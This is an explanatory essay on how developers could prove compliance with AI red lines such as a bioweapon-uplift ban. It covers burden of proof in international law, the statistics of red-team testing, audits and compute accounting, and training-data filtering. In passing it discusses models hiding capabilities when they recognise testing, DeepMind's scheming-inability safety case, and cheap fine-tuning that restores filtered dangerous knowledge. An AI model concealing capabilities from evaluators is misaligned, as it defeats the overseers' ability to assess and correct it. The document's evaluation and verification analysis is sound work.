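# Proving How an AI Model Was Built and Tested Instead of Proving That It Lacks a Capability

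## What must a developer prove, and why is absence hard to prove?

Scientists and policymakers have proposed *red lines* for artificial intelligence, which are capabilities, behaviours or uses that an agreement or a law would forbid outright. Any such ban needs a way to settle accusations. Testing the accused model can show that it has a dangerous capability, but is much less reliable for showing that it has none, so an innocent developer may have no way to prove it. One answer is to ask developers instead for facts that somebody can check: which data and how much computing power went into the model, whether the developer ran the prescribed tests, and whether an outside auditor will vouch for the records.

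Suppose several states sign an agreement banning AI models that give substantial help in making a biological weapon. One of them, State A, accuses Developer B, a company in another member state, of training such a model. Developer B denies it. Nobody has made a weapon with the model, and State A has no transcript of the model explaining how to make one. State A knows only that the model is large and good at biology.

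The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists, proposed a similar ban in Beijing. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would bar AI systems from substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. It would also make developers responsible for demonstrating convincingly that they will not cross this line, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

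### What the agreement forbids

Developer B may reply that its model refuses every request of this kind. That claim is about the model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do, measured as a rate under stated conditions. A ban on dangerous models more naturally concerns *capability*, meaning what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a similar distinction between whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend and what it can enable a particular actor to accomplish.

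OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's flagship model, reports a test of what models tend to do. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond their authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This result doesn't establish whether Astra is able to go beyond its target. The difference between tendency and ability matters for a weapons ban because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train away its refusals and keep its knowledge.

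The word "substantial" needs a baseline too. Textbooks also help people learn biology, so the relevant quantity is *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with the model and without it. If the agreement doesn't set a figure for uplift, State A and Developer B could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether there was a breach.

### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

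The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if nobody proves the disputed fact. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains that the term covers two duties, a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. The two can fall on different parties. Suppose State A must persuade the tribunal and Developer B must produce its test records. B risks losing if it produces nothing, but if it produces the records and the tribunal is still undecided, the tribunal must find for B. If B had the duty to persuade instead, the same undecided tribunal would have to find against it. Evidence about capabilities is so often inconclusive that the choice of which side must persuade may decide more cases than any test does.

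The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, divided the burden of proof in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case in which records were missing. Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had unlawfully arrested and expelled Diallo, a Guinean businessman. Whoever alleges a fact must ordinarily prove it, but the Court held that this rule is not absolute. When the complaint is that a public authority denied someone his procedural guarantees, a court cannot generally require the complainant to prove that negative, because the authority can usually produce documents showing what it did. Congo claimed that it had released Diallo two days after his arrest and rearrested him about two months later, but it had no document for either event, and the Court found that he had been detained continuously for 66 days. Guinea also alleged a second detention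 of 17 days but offered no evidence for it, and the Court accepted only the days that Congo admitted.

State A would like to be in Guinea's position and tell Developer B to produce its documents. The analogy holds only in part, because a release from prison normally produces a document and the absence of a capability does not. The Court said that it would not always draw a conclusion from a missing document, since some obligations produce paperwork and others do not.

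The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for a fact to count as proved. Criminal courts commonly require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and civil courts a balance of probabilities. International practice is looser. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) finds three standards in the decisions of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), including a preponderance of the evidence and a weaker prima facie standard, under which evidence is enough if the other side does not rebut it. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal memorandum on the website of the Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, quotes Judge Higgins in the ICJ's *Oil Platforms* case, who saw general agreement that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence.

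Her principle protects Developer B if State A has to prove a breach, since a company could hardly face a graver charge. But if B has to prove its innocence, a prudent tribunal will want more evidence of absence the worse the possible harm is.

### What a clean set of tests establishes

A model can help make a weapon if even one way of asking works, so State A could prove that it can with a single transcript that others can reproduce. To prove that the model cannot help, Developer B would have to show that every way of asking fails. It can offer only failed attempts, and their value as evidence depends on how many there are.

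Let p be the true rate at which attempts to get the forbidden help succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Developer B therefore needs 299 trials with no successes to bound the rate at 1%, and 2,995 to bound it at 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formula to work published in 1983 and applies it to current tests of AI models. Kaur works in the research arm of a security vendor, but anyone can check the calculations. The last column below uses a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests.

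| True success rate | Clean trials needed to bound the rate at this level | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A test that finds nothing is good evidence against common misbehaviour, and Kaur criticises people who dismiss such tests altogether. But it is close to worthless for ruling out rare successes, which State A fears because an attacker can retry. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

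Kaur also connects the number of trials to the standard of proof. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers wrongly clearing a model a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying one, the regulator needs evidence strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. It takes 915 clean trials to favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by that much. The number rises to 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower, and to 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower.

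A statistical test assigns the burden of proof by its choice of *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands when the data are too thin to overturn it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the burden on the party claiming absence. They fix a safety threshold, and the evaluator may call the capability absent only if the number of successes in n independent trials is implausibly low for a model at that threshold. With no successes, this reduces to the calculation above. They apply their tools to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations that reported a missing capability were underpowered, meaning too small to support that finding at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may still be safe, but the evaluators claimed more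 than their data supported.

Experiments on people often place the burden of proof on showing harm rather than safety. A study that gives some volunteers a model and others only the internet usually takes "no uplift" as its null hypothesis, so a small, noisy study will find no significant difference and make the model look harmless. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests instead, which require researchers to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. It also recommends samples large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time.

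Trials cost money, especially if experts must grade the answers, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest running fewer of them by using a *sequential probability ratio test*. After every trial, the evaluator compares how likely the results so far would be if the capability were present with how likely they would be if it were absent, and she stops once the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on software testing for AI agents, gives the example of telling an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that has slipped to 80%. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent still succeeds 90% of the time and 34 if it has slipped to 80%.

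Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving in trials at up to 40% when a capability is truly absent. However, a rule that clears a model after fewer than 299 trials without a success will pass a model with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time. The saving must therefore come from larger test designs that allow for an occasional success.

### What the bound leaves out

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions that matter. Test writers tend to produce families of similar prompts from a handful of templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, Developer B's 299 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent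 ones, and as a rough guide the bound rises from 1% to a little over 3%.

Untried prompts are a worse problem, because a test without failures sets no limit on failures with prompts unlike those tested. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts.

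Attackers also adapt each probe to the model's last answer. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred such probes as one trial, because the probes depend on one another, but one campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team's method draws out forbidden help from 90% of dangerous models and appears to do so from 10% of acceptable ones. If the method fails on Developer B's model, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. By Kaur's reckoning, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence when the rate in question is 0.1%. But the team has to know the 90% figure, which it can learn only by trying the method on a *positive control*, a model that certainly has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

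*Elicitation*, testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, can change a score more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The difference came mainly from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra saved. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the scores were even further apart, at 17.5% and 98.0%.

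Puzzle games are very different from biology, but a tester who used only the Standard harness would have reported 62.7% in good faith and badly underestimated what Astra could do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had found the same effect a few weeks earlier, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were unexpectedly low. A developer whose model does badly on an intelligence test has a strong incentive to look for a better harness, but Developer B has a strong incentive to stop looking, because its test measures weapons knowledge. No harness can permanently establish that a model lacks a capability, since anyone who holds the weights can train the model further after the tests.

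A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it hides a capability during testing, the positive control overstates how well the testers' method would detect that capability, because the reference model used as the control hides nothing.

Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review of it by six outside reviewers. They praised its clarity but found that it never defined severe harm, and they could not tell whether "the model" included the memory, tools and software around it. DeepMind had argued that severe harm would take the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers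 answered with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. A model could therefore fail every test of stealth and still be able to do severe harm.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rebuilds the DeepMind case and lists the objections that remain. Two it rates as high for the inability argument are that a model might recognise the tests, and that tools and accumulated context might add an ability the tested model lacked. It gives strong reasons for removing the inability argument and relying on safeguards.

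Researchers disagree about whether better elicitation could make such arguments sound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly a model can score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator picks the measure, builds a stand-in task, elicits the best performance she can and extrapolates from the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) denies that evaluations can establish upper bounds on capabilities. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes a middle position, that the argument is good for systems of low capability but confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. That seems right, though the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the margin between result and threshold has to be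 very wide, since a tester who saw Astra at 17.5% would have thought it far from almost any threshold.

### Proving a negative

Anyone can prove a negative if they can list all the cases and check each one, despite the common saying that it can't be done. Logicians call this *proof by exhaustion*. Emptying a drawer proves that it contains no passport, and checking the five numbers between 23 and 29 proves that none of them is prime. Developer B's model has too many cases to check this way. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible prompts that are 100 pieces long, and attaching a tool or retraining the weights adds more cases.

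In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this difficulty as part of a wider problem, which is that it is harder to show that something doesn't exist than to show that it does. A state can prove it has a capability by using it, and they note that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To show that it lacks the capability, the state may have to supply a lot of evidence of several kinds. The same asymmetry applies to people and places. For example, a developer can give a credible account of what a given team does all day but can hardly show that no other team exists.

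Harack and colleagues describe a process in which inspectors focus on declared sites, objects and people, where the claims are concrete and limited in number, and search separately for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations. Inspectors also track inputs that exist in known, finite amounts, which gives them a limited set to check. One such method is compute accounting. If Developer B has 10,000 AI chips and can account for the work of 9,500, then any secret training ran on the remaining 500. The inference fails if B has chips that the inspectors don't know about, and Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make the count misleading. They add that money and skilled people are also finite, so the more a country puts into chips that others know about, the less it has left for a hidden supply.

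## How can a positive fact stand in for proof of absence?

If Developer B accounts for 9,500 of its chips, it has proved something about how it uses its computing power, but State A's accusation is about what B's model can do. *Process evidence* is evidence of how a developer built, tested and managed a model, and *outcome evidence* is evidence of what the finished model can do, tends to do or has done. One test can supply both, since its score is outcome evidence and the log of who ran it, on which version of the model and by what method is process evidence.

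Developer B could offer four kinds of process evidence. *Records* document the data, computing power and decisions that went into the model. *Technical proofs* use cryptography or special chips to let an outsider check such records without taking B's word. A *test procedure* fixes in advance how testers examine and score the model, and B can show that they followed it. In an *audit*, an independent examiner compares B's claims with the evidence and gives an opinion.

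Some of this evidence is easier to produce than the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed certificates showing how large a workload was or how many hours a device ran. It also discusses more detailed checks, such as whether a dataset contains material relevant to building weapons and whether the developer ran certain safety tests. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype for smaller models. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform, which returns the trained model with a signed list of what went into it. A verifier checks the signatures and the *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, far short of what Developer B's model would require.

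An agreement can use process evidence in three ways. It can let a tribunal weigh that evidence with the other evidence when deciding whether the forbidden capability is absent. It can require the tribunal to presume absence once B has proved certain facts. Or it can require B to follow the process, so that B is in breach if it doesn't, whatever its model can do.

### How much a pass is worth

If the tribunal treats a passed check simply as evidence, the value of the pass depends mainly on how often violators pass too. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 developers have a model that crosses the red line, so the chance of breach before any check is 10%. Of the 900 compliant developers, 95% pass, which makes 855. If 30% of the violators also pass, 30 of the 885 developers that passed are in breach:

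P(breach | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

If 90% of the violators pass, 90 of the 945 developers that passed are in breach, and the tribunal has learned almost nothing.

| Share of violators that pass (invented) | Chance of breach after a pass | Chance of breach after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 67.9% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 60.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18.2% |

Failing fewer compliant developers would hardly change this. Even if all of them passed, the 9.5% would drop only to 9.1%. A weak check also produces mostly false alarms. In the last row, 45 compliant developers fail, compared with 10 violators.

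Violators can easily pass a check that doesn't require them to stop the violation. A company that is secretly building a weapons model can keep excellent records of its other models. Developers can also violate a limit unintentionally. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that developers do not know what a system will be able to do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. A developer could therefore follow every instruction, keep honest records, pass any check on its honesty, and still end up with a model that crosses the line.

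Further checks help if a violator would have to defeat each of them separately. With the 30% pass rate, two independent passes lower the chance of breach to about 1.1%. But if the same omission gets a violator through both checks, the second pass lowers the chance almost no further. This may happen when an auditor reads the records that B has already shown to State A.

The result also depends on how likely a breach seemed before the check. If State A had good intelligence about Developer B and the tribunal began from even odds of a breach, a pass on the same check would leave a 24% chance of one.

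When drafters create a presumption, they decide in advance how much a pass counts. Once B shows that it passed, the tribunal must treat the capability as absent unless State A proves otherwise, though some forms of presumption are weaker than this. If 90% of violators pass the check, such a rule would give B a favourable finding on evidence that barely changes the odds. The drafters might still have reasons to adopt it, such as encouraging developers to take part, but those reasons have little to do with whether the model is safe.

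### When the process is the duty

International lawyers distinguish *obligations of result*, which require a party to bring about a particular outcome, from *obligations of conduct*, which require it to make a certain effort. A party that makes the required effort has not breached an obligation of conduct, even if the outcome does not follow.

A rule that no developer may have a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon imposes an obligation of result. If Developer B's model gives that help, B has broken the rule, however careful B was. A rule that every developer must run prescribed tests and act on the findings imposes an obligation of conduct. B complies if it runs the tests properly and acts on what they find, even if they miss a danger. If B skips the tests, it breaks the rule even if its model is harmless. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a lawyer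 could call running a named test a result in itself, but with respect to preventing weapons it is still an obligation of conduct.

In the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained about two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission of such plans and notify Argentina through it, and required both states to protect the river from pollution. The Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations, but by eleven votes to three that it had not broken its substantive ones, which included preventing pollution.

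The two parts of the case required different evidence. For much of the procedural part, the Court needed only to compare dates. Uruguay gave the first mill its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and notified Argentina only afterwards, on 27 October and 7 November. Uruguay answered that the companies themselves had told the commission about the mills, but the Court held that this could not replace Uruguay's own duty to inform it. On pollution, the two states argued about river currents, malformed microscopic animals, clams that had lost fat and raised dioxin levels in one fish. The Court found no clear link between the mill and the harm to wildlife.

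Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove the mill would do no significant damage, because the treaty took a precautionary approach. The Court held that precaution may help in interpreting a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina therefore had to prove the harm and could not, though it won on procedure. State A could likewise fail to prove what Developer B's model can do but still prove that B skipped a test.

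Argentina also argued that violating the treaty's procedural obligations automatically meant violating its substantive ones. The Court found nothing in the treaty to support this, and nothing that let a state satisfy its substantive obligations by following the procedure alone. Unless an AI agreement provided otherwise, a tribunal following the same reasoning would not clear B's model just because the paperwork was perfect, or condemn it just because a document was missing.

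The Court treated its finding of a breach as sufficient satisfaction for Argentina and declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. If drafters want a skipped test to have consequences for the model, such as a ban on its use until B runs the test, they should write them into the agreement.

Developer B is a company, and an agreement between states would ordinarily bind B's home state rather than B. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered a similar arrangement in its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. Companies may explore and mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors them, and the sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that they obey the rules. The Chamber drew on *Pulp Mills* and read this as an obligation of conduct. The state must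 do its utmost to secure compliance through its laws and administration, but it is not automatically liable when a company breaks the rules. On this model, if B crossed the red line, State A might have no claim against B's home state as long as that state had regulated and supervised B with due diligence.

Due diligence is harder to check than a date. ITLOS described it as a variable concept. Measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as science advances, and riskier activities require stricter care. A state also fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger because the science is incomplete.

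The Chamber also listed more direct duties, including carrying out environmental impact assessments, and said that performing them counts towards due diligence. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise combine specific steps with a general duty of care. State A could check whether the steps were completed, and the general duty would cover a home state that made B complete every step but then ignored an alarming test result.

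### Negatives hidden in positive claims

Nobody had to examine everything else Uruguay did that year to establish whether it had notified Argentina before authorising the mill. Many claims about AI training look equally positive but contain a hidden negative. Suppose Developer B proves that it trained its model on a collection of scientific papers, none of which concerns dangerous pathogens. This helps B only if it trained the model on nothing else. B could also have trained it on a manual on pathogens, and its evidence about the papers would still be true.

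The words "and on nothing else" are a *completeness claim*, a claim that a set of records leaves out nothing relevant. Claims about tests and audits often depend on one too. A good test result is less impressive if B ran the test twenty times and reported only the best run, and it may be worthless if B has trained the model further since. An auditor's approval of the records means little if B withheld some of them. Weapons inspectors face the same difficulty when a state declares its stocks.

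A signed training record may not cover everything B trained. A verifier using *AIBoMGen* can check that the record is authentic and unaltered, but B could train another model on machines outside the platform. A record can also be false even when all its parts are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of "gluing" attacks, in which a developer presents segments of different training runs as consecutive portions of one run.

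Developer B has therefore replaced one negative claim with another. This can still be worthwhile, because chips are easier to count than prompts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could use compute accounting to prove that it had not trained a model above a given size. The developer would describe its workloads, which are positive facts, and support the claim that the list is complete by showing that those workloads account for the total capacity of its known data centres.

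*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests grouping chips into small pods and restricting the connections between the pods. Training one model across many pods requires them to exchange updates constantly, which the restricted connections would make too slow. Inspectors could then rule out a large training run across the pods without knowing what each pod had been doing.

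Another possibility is to start with the models in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists one constraint under which a model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. If an agreement required this, State A wouldn't have to find the secret training run, because a widely used model without a declared history would already be in breach. However, a weapons programme might need to run its model on only a few machines, in which case the requirement wouldn't cover it.

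### From the evidence to the model

Even if Developer B's records are true and complete, they describe only how B made the model, while the tribunal wants to know what the model can do. The tribunal therefore needs a *linking premise*, a general claim that connects what B has proved to a conclusion about the model.

| What Developer B proves | What must also be true for the capability to be absent |
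|---|---|
| Records: B used this data and this much computing power | The records are complete, and no model made from these inputs could have the capability |
| Technical proof: these weights came from the declared training procedure | That procedure could not produce the capability, and nobody has trained the weights further |
| Test procedure: testers followed the protocol, and the model scored below the threshold | The tests cover every relevant threat, a model that fails them cannot do the real task, and the testers brought out its best performance |
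| Audit: an independent examiner accepts B's claims | The examiner saw everything relevant, and the claims support a conclusion about the capability through one of the premises above |

The premise about data is doubtful if the model could work out dangerous methods from permitted science or look them up with a search tool. If the agreement bans training runs above a certain size, a complete count of B's computation is enough to show whether B complied. The tribunal needs a premise about computing power only if the agreement bans a capability, because someone must then also establish that models from smaller training runs don't have it. A technical proof gives State A a reason to believe the records, but it doesn't make either premise more plausible.

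Barnett and Thiergart describe the assumptions behind tests in more detail. Evaluators must have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm. The test must consist of tasks that any system would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm in another way. The evaluators must also have elicited the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that unless these assumptions are justified, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

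Each premise adds doubt. If the three premises are independent and a tribunal is 90% sure of each, it should be only about 73% sure that all of them hold.

Developer B has one advantage here. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions may be justifiable when the danger is people misusing a model, because experts can study what attackers would try, although this is harder when attackers have a state's resources. They see no way at present to justify full elicitation when the danger is a system acting on its own. For misuse, they suggest giving evaluators more access than the public gets, including a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. This helps if attackers have only monitored access, but it gives evaluators no advantage over a thief who has copied the weights.

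*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), however, considers it infeasible to list all of an AI system's hazards before it operates, as engineers traditionally do for other systems, because new capabilities and risks come to light only after testing that resembles deployment. Yet it also says that evidence should emphasise completeness of evaluation coverage. The two positions are compatible if "complete" means covering every threat on an agreed list, but then B's evidence cannot settle anything about threats missing from the list.

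Developers seldom state their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and 10 of them scored 10% or less on setting out the assumptions that their assurance measures depend on. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that such measures require assumptions, though it did not spell them out for particular measures. These scores concern measures against losing control of AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence of how well companies would defend a claim about weapons.

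Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions, where this is safe, and have outside experts review the justifications. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Developer B would then face nearly its original difficulty, because saying that testers have brought out everything a model can do amounts to saying that nothing is left to find. If the agreement required only that B run the tests, B would not have to defend this claim, but State A would still not know whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

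## What do records of training data and compute show?

Even if Developer B's records of its training data and compute are true, State A still has to work out whether the resulting model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What a useful data record contains

State A could learn little from the records that developers publish. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer of Beam, a language model, removed duplicate text, personal data and not-safe-for-work material, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what several leading developers had published about filtering harmful content out of their training data. None of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had removed it, how much they had removed, or how they had evaluated the result.

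The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. The template is meant mainly for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, so it only partly serves State A's purpose.

| Item | What State A needs to know | What the EU template asks for |
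|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every dataset, with the date and a fingerprint of the copy B used | The names of large public datasets and of the most heavily scraped websites, with general descriptions of the rest |
| Filters | The rule, the cut-off, how much it removed and how often it made mistakes | A general description of measures against illegal content |
| Versions | Which data went into which set of weights | The model versions that the summary covers |
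| Synthetic data | Which model wrote it, and what that model had learned from | Which models generated it |
| Later training | A separate list for each stage | Fine-tuning data, within the same summary |

The filters matter most, because a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is legal, and B could complete the template honestly after training its model on thousands of such papers. Synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model, is nearly as important, because it can pass on information from that model's own training. If B's records describe the synthetic text but not the model that generated it, State A cannot tell where the information came from.

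B would have to show the fuller record to inspectors in confidence, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a list of everything B removed as too dangerous would direct anyone who wanted a weapon to useful material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the data they had filtered out.

### What removing the dangerous text does

If B's record shows that it removed all text on dangerous pathogens, State A needs to know how that removal affects a model. *Deep Ignorance* is the most direct test so far. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The team trained one model on all the data and the others on data filtered to exclude biology documents that might bear on weapons.

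The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a list and sent any document with two or more of them to a *classifier*, a small model trained to judge whether the text was hazardous. More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computation as the training itself. The strictest version of the filter had no classifier and discarded everything the word search caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller set for the final stage of training.

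The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

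This is good evidence that a filter can keep a particular body of facts out of a model, but weaker evidence about Developer B. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original exam, so the filter was suppressing a fairly modest ability. The exam also tests recall of facts, and helping a person through months of laboratory work takes much more than recall.

B's model is also far larger, and experiments on size are somewhat encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with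 about a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was about a 30th. Both methods had larger effects on larger models, though even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

Filtering training data appears to work for limiting what a model knows, but much less well for changing how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can be abusive without any specific knowledge. If so, a data record could support a claim about what B's model knows but would provide little evidence of how it tends to behave.

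### How a model can learn what the record leaves out

A model can pick up an ability from very little training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, a few of which contained short French phrases. Researchers could still get it to produce some basic French. A record describing the data as English would have been accurate for practical purposes, but a reader who inferred from it that the model could not produce French would have been wrong.

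A model can also generalise from related material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. The filtering is realistic, because the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses out of their training data as a safeguard. Even the models trained without viral proteins got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as their size increased, presumably because viral proteins have something in common with others. Their improvement was about 36% as large as that of the unfiltered models.

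*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved. It also says nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. State A should therefore assume that B's filter lowers the chance of a breach, but by an amount nobody has measured at the relevant scale.

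The user can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. So if Developer B's model can search the internet, a record of its training data covers only part of the information it can use.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model may offer little uplift, since a person who can find the paper can read it. This argument is persuasive when one summary contains the answer, but less so for a model that can combine hundreds of papers and explain why an experiment failed.

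The researchers also tried *circuit breaking*, additional training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

### How much retraining undoes a filter

Someone who has the weights can put the knowledge back through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models that had only received safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back at all, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. But they warn that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms,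 and that a better attack might succeed sooner.

Later studies found filters much easier to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins with $47 to $79 of computing time. They estimate that a fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they treat such a run as enough to recover the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance*, however, reports that its models resisted attacks of that length.

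In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen the filter. They removed medical documents from the training data and, at regular intervals during training, used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With filtering alone, their model of about one billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding the suppression raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the tokens in the model's original training.

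These figures conflict less with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* than they seem to, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured exam scores, in a different subject and with a larger model. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. This disagreement may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

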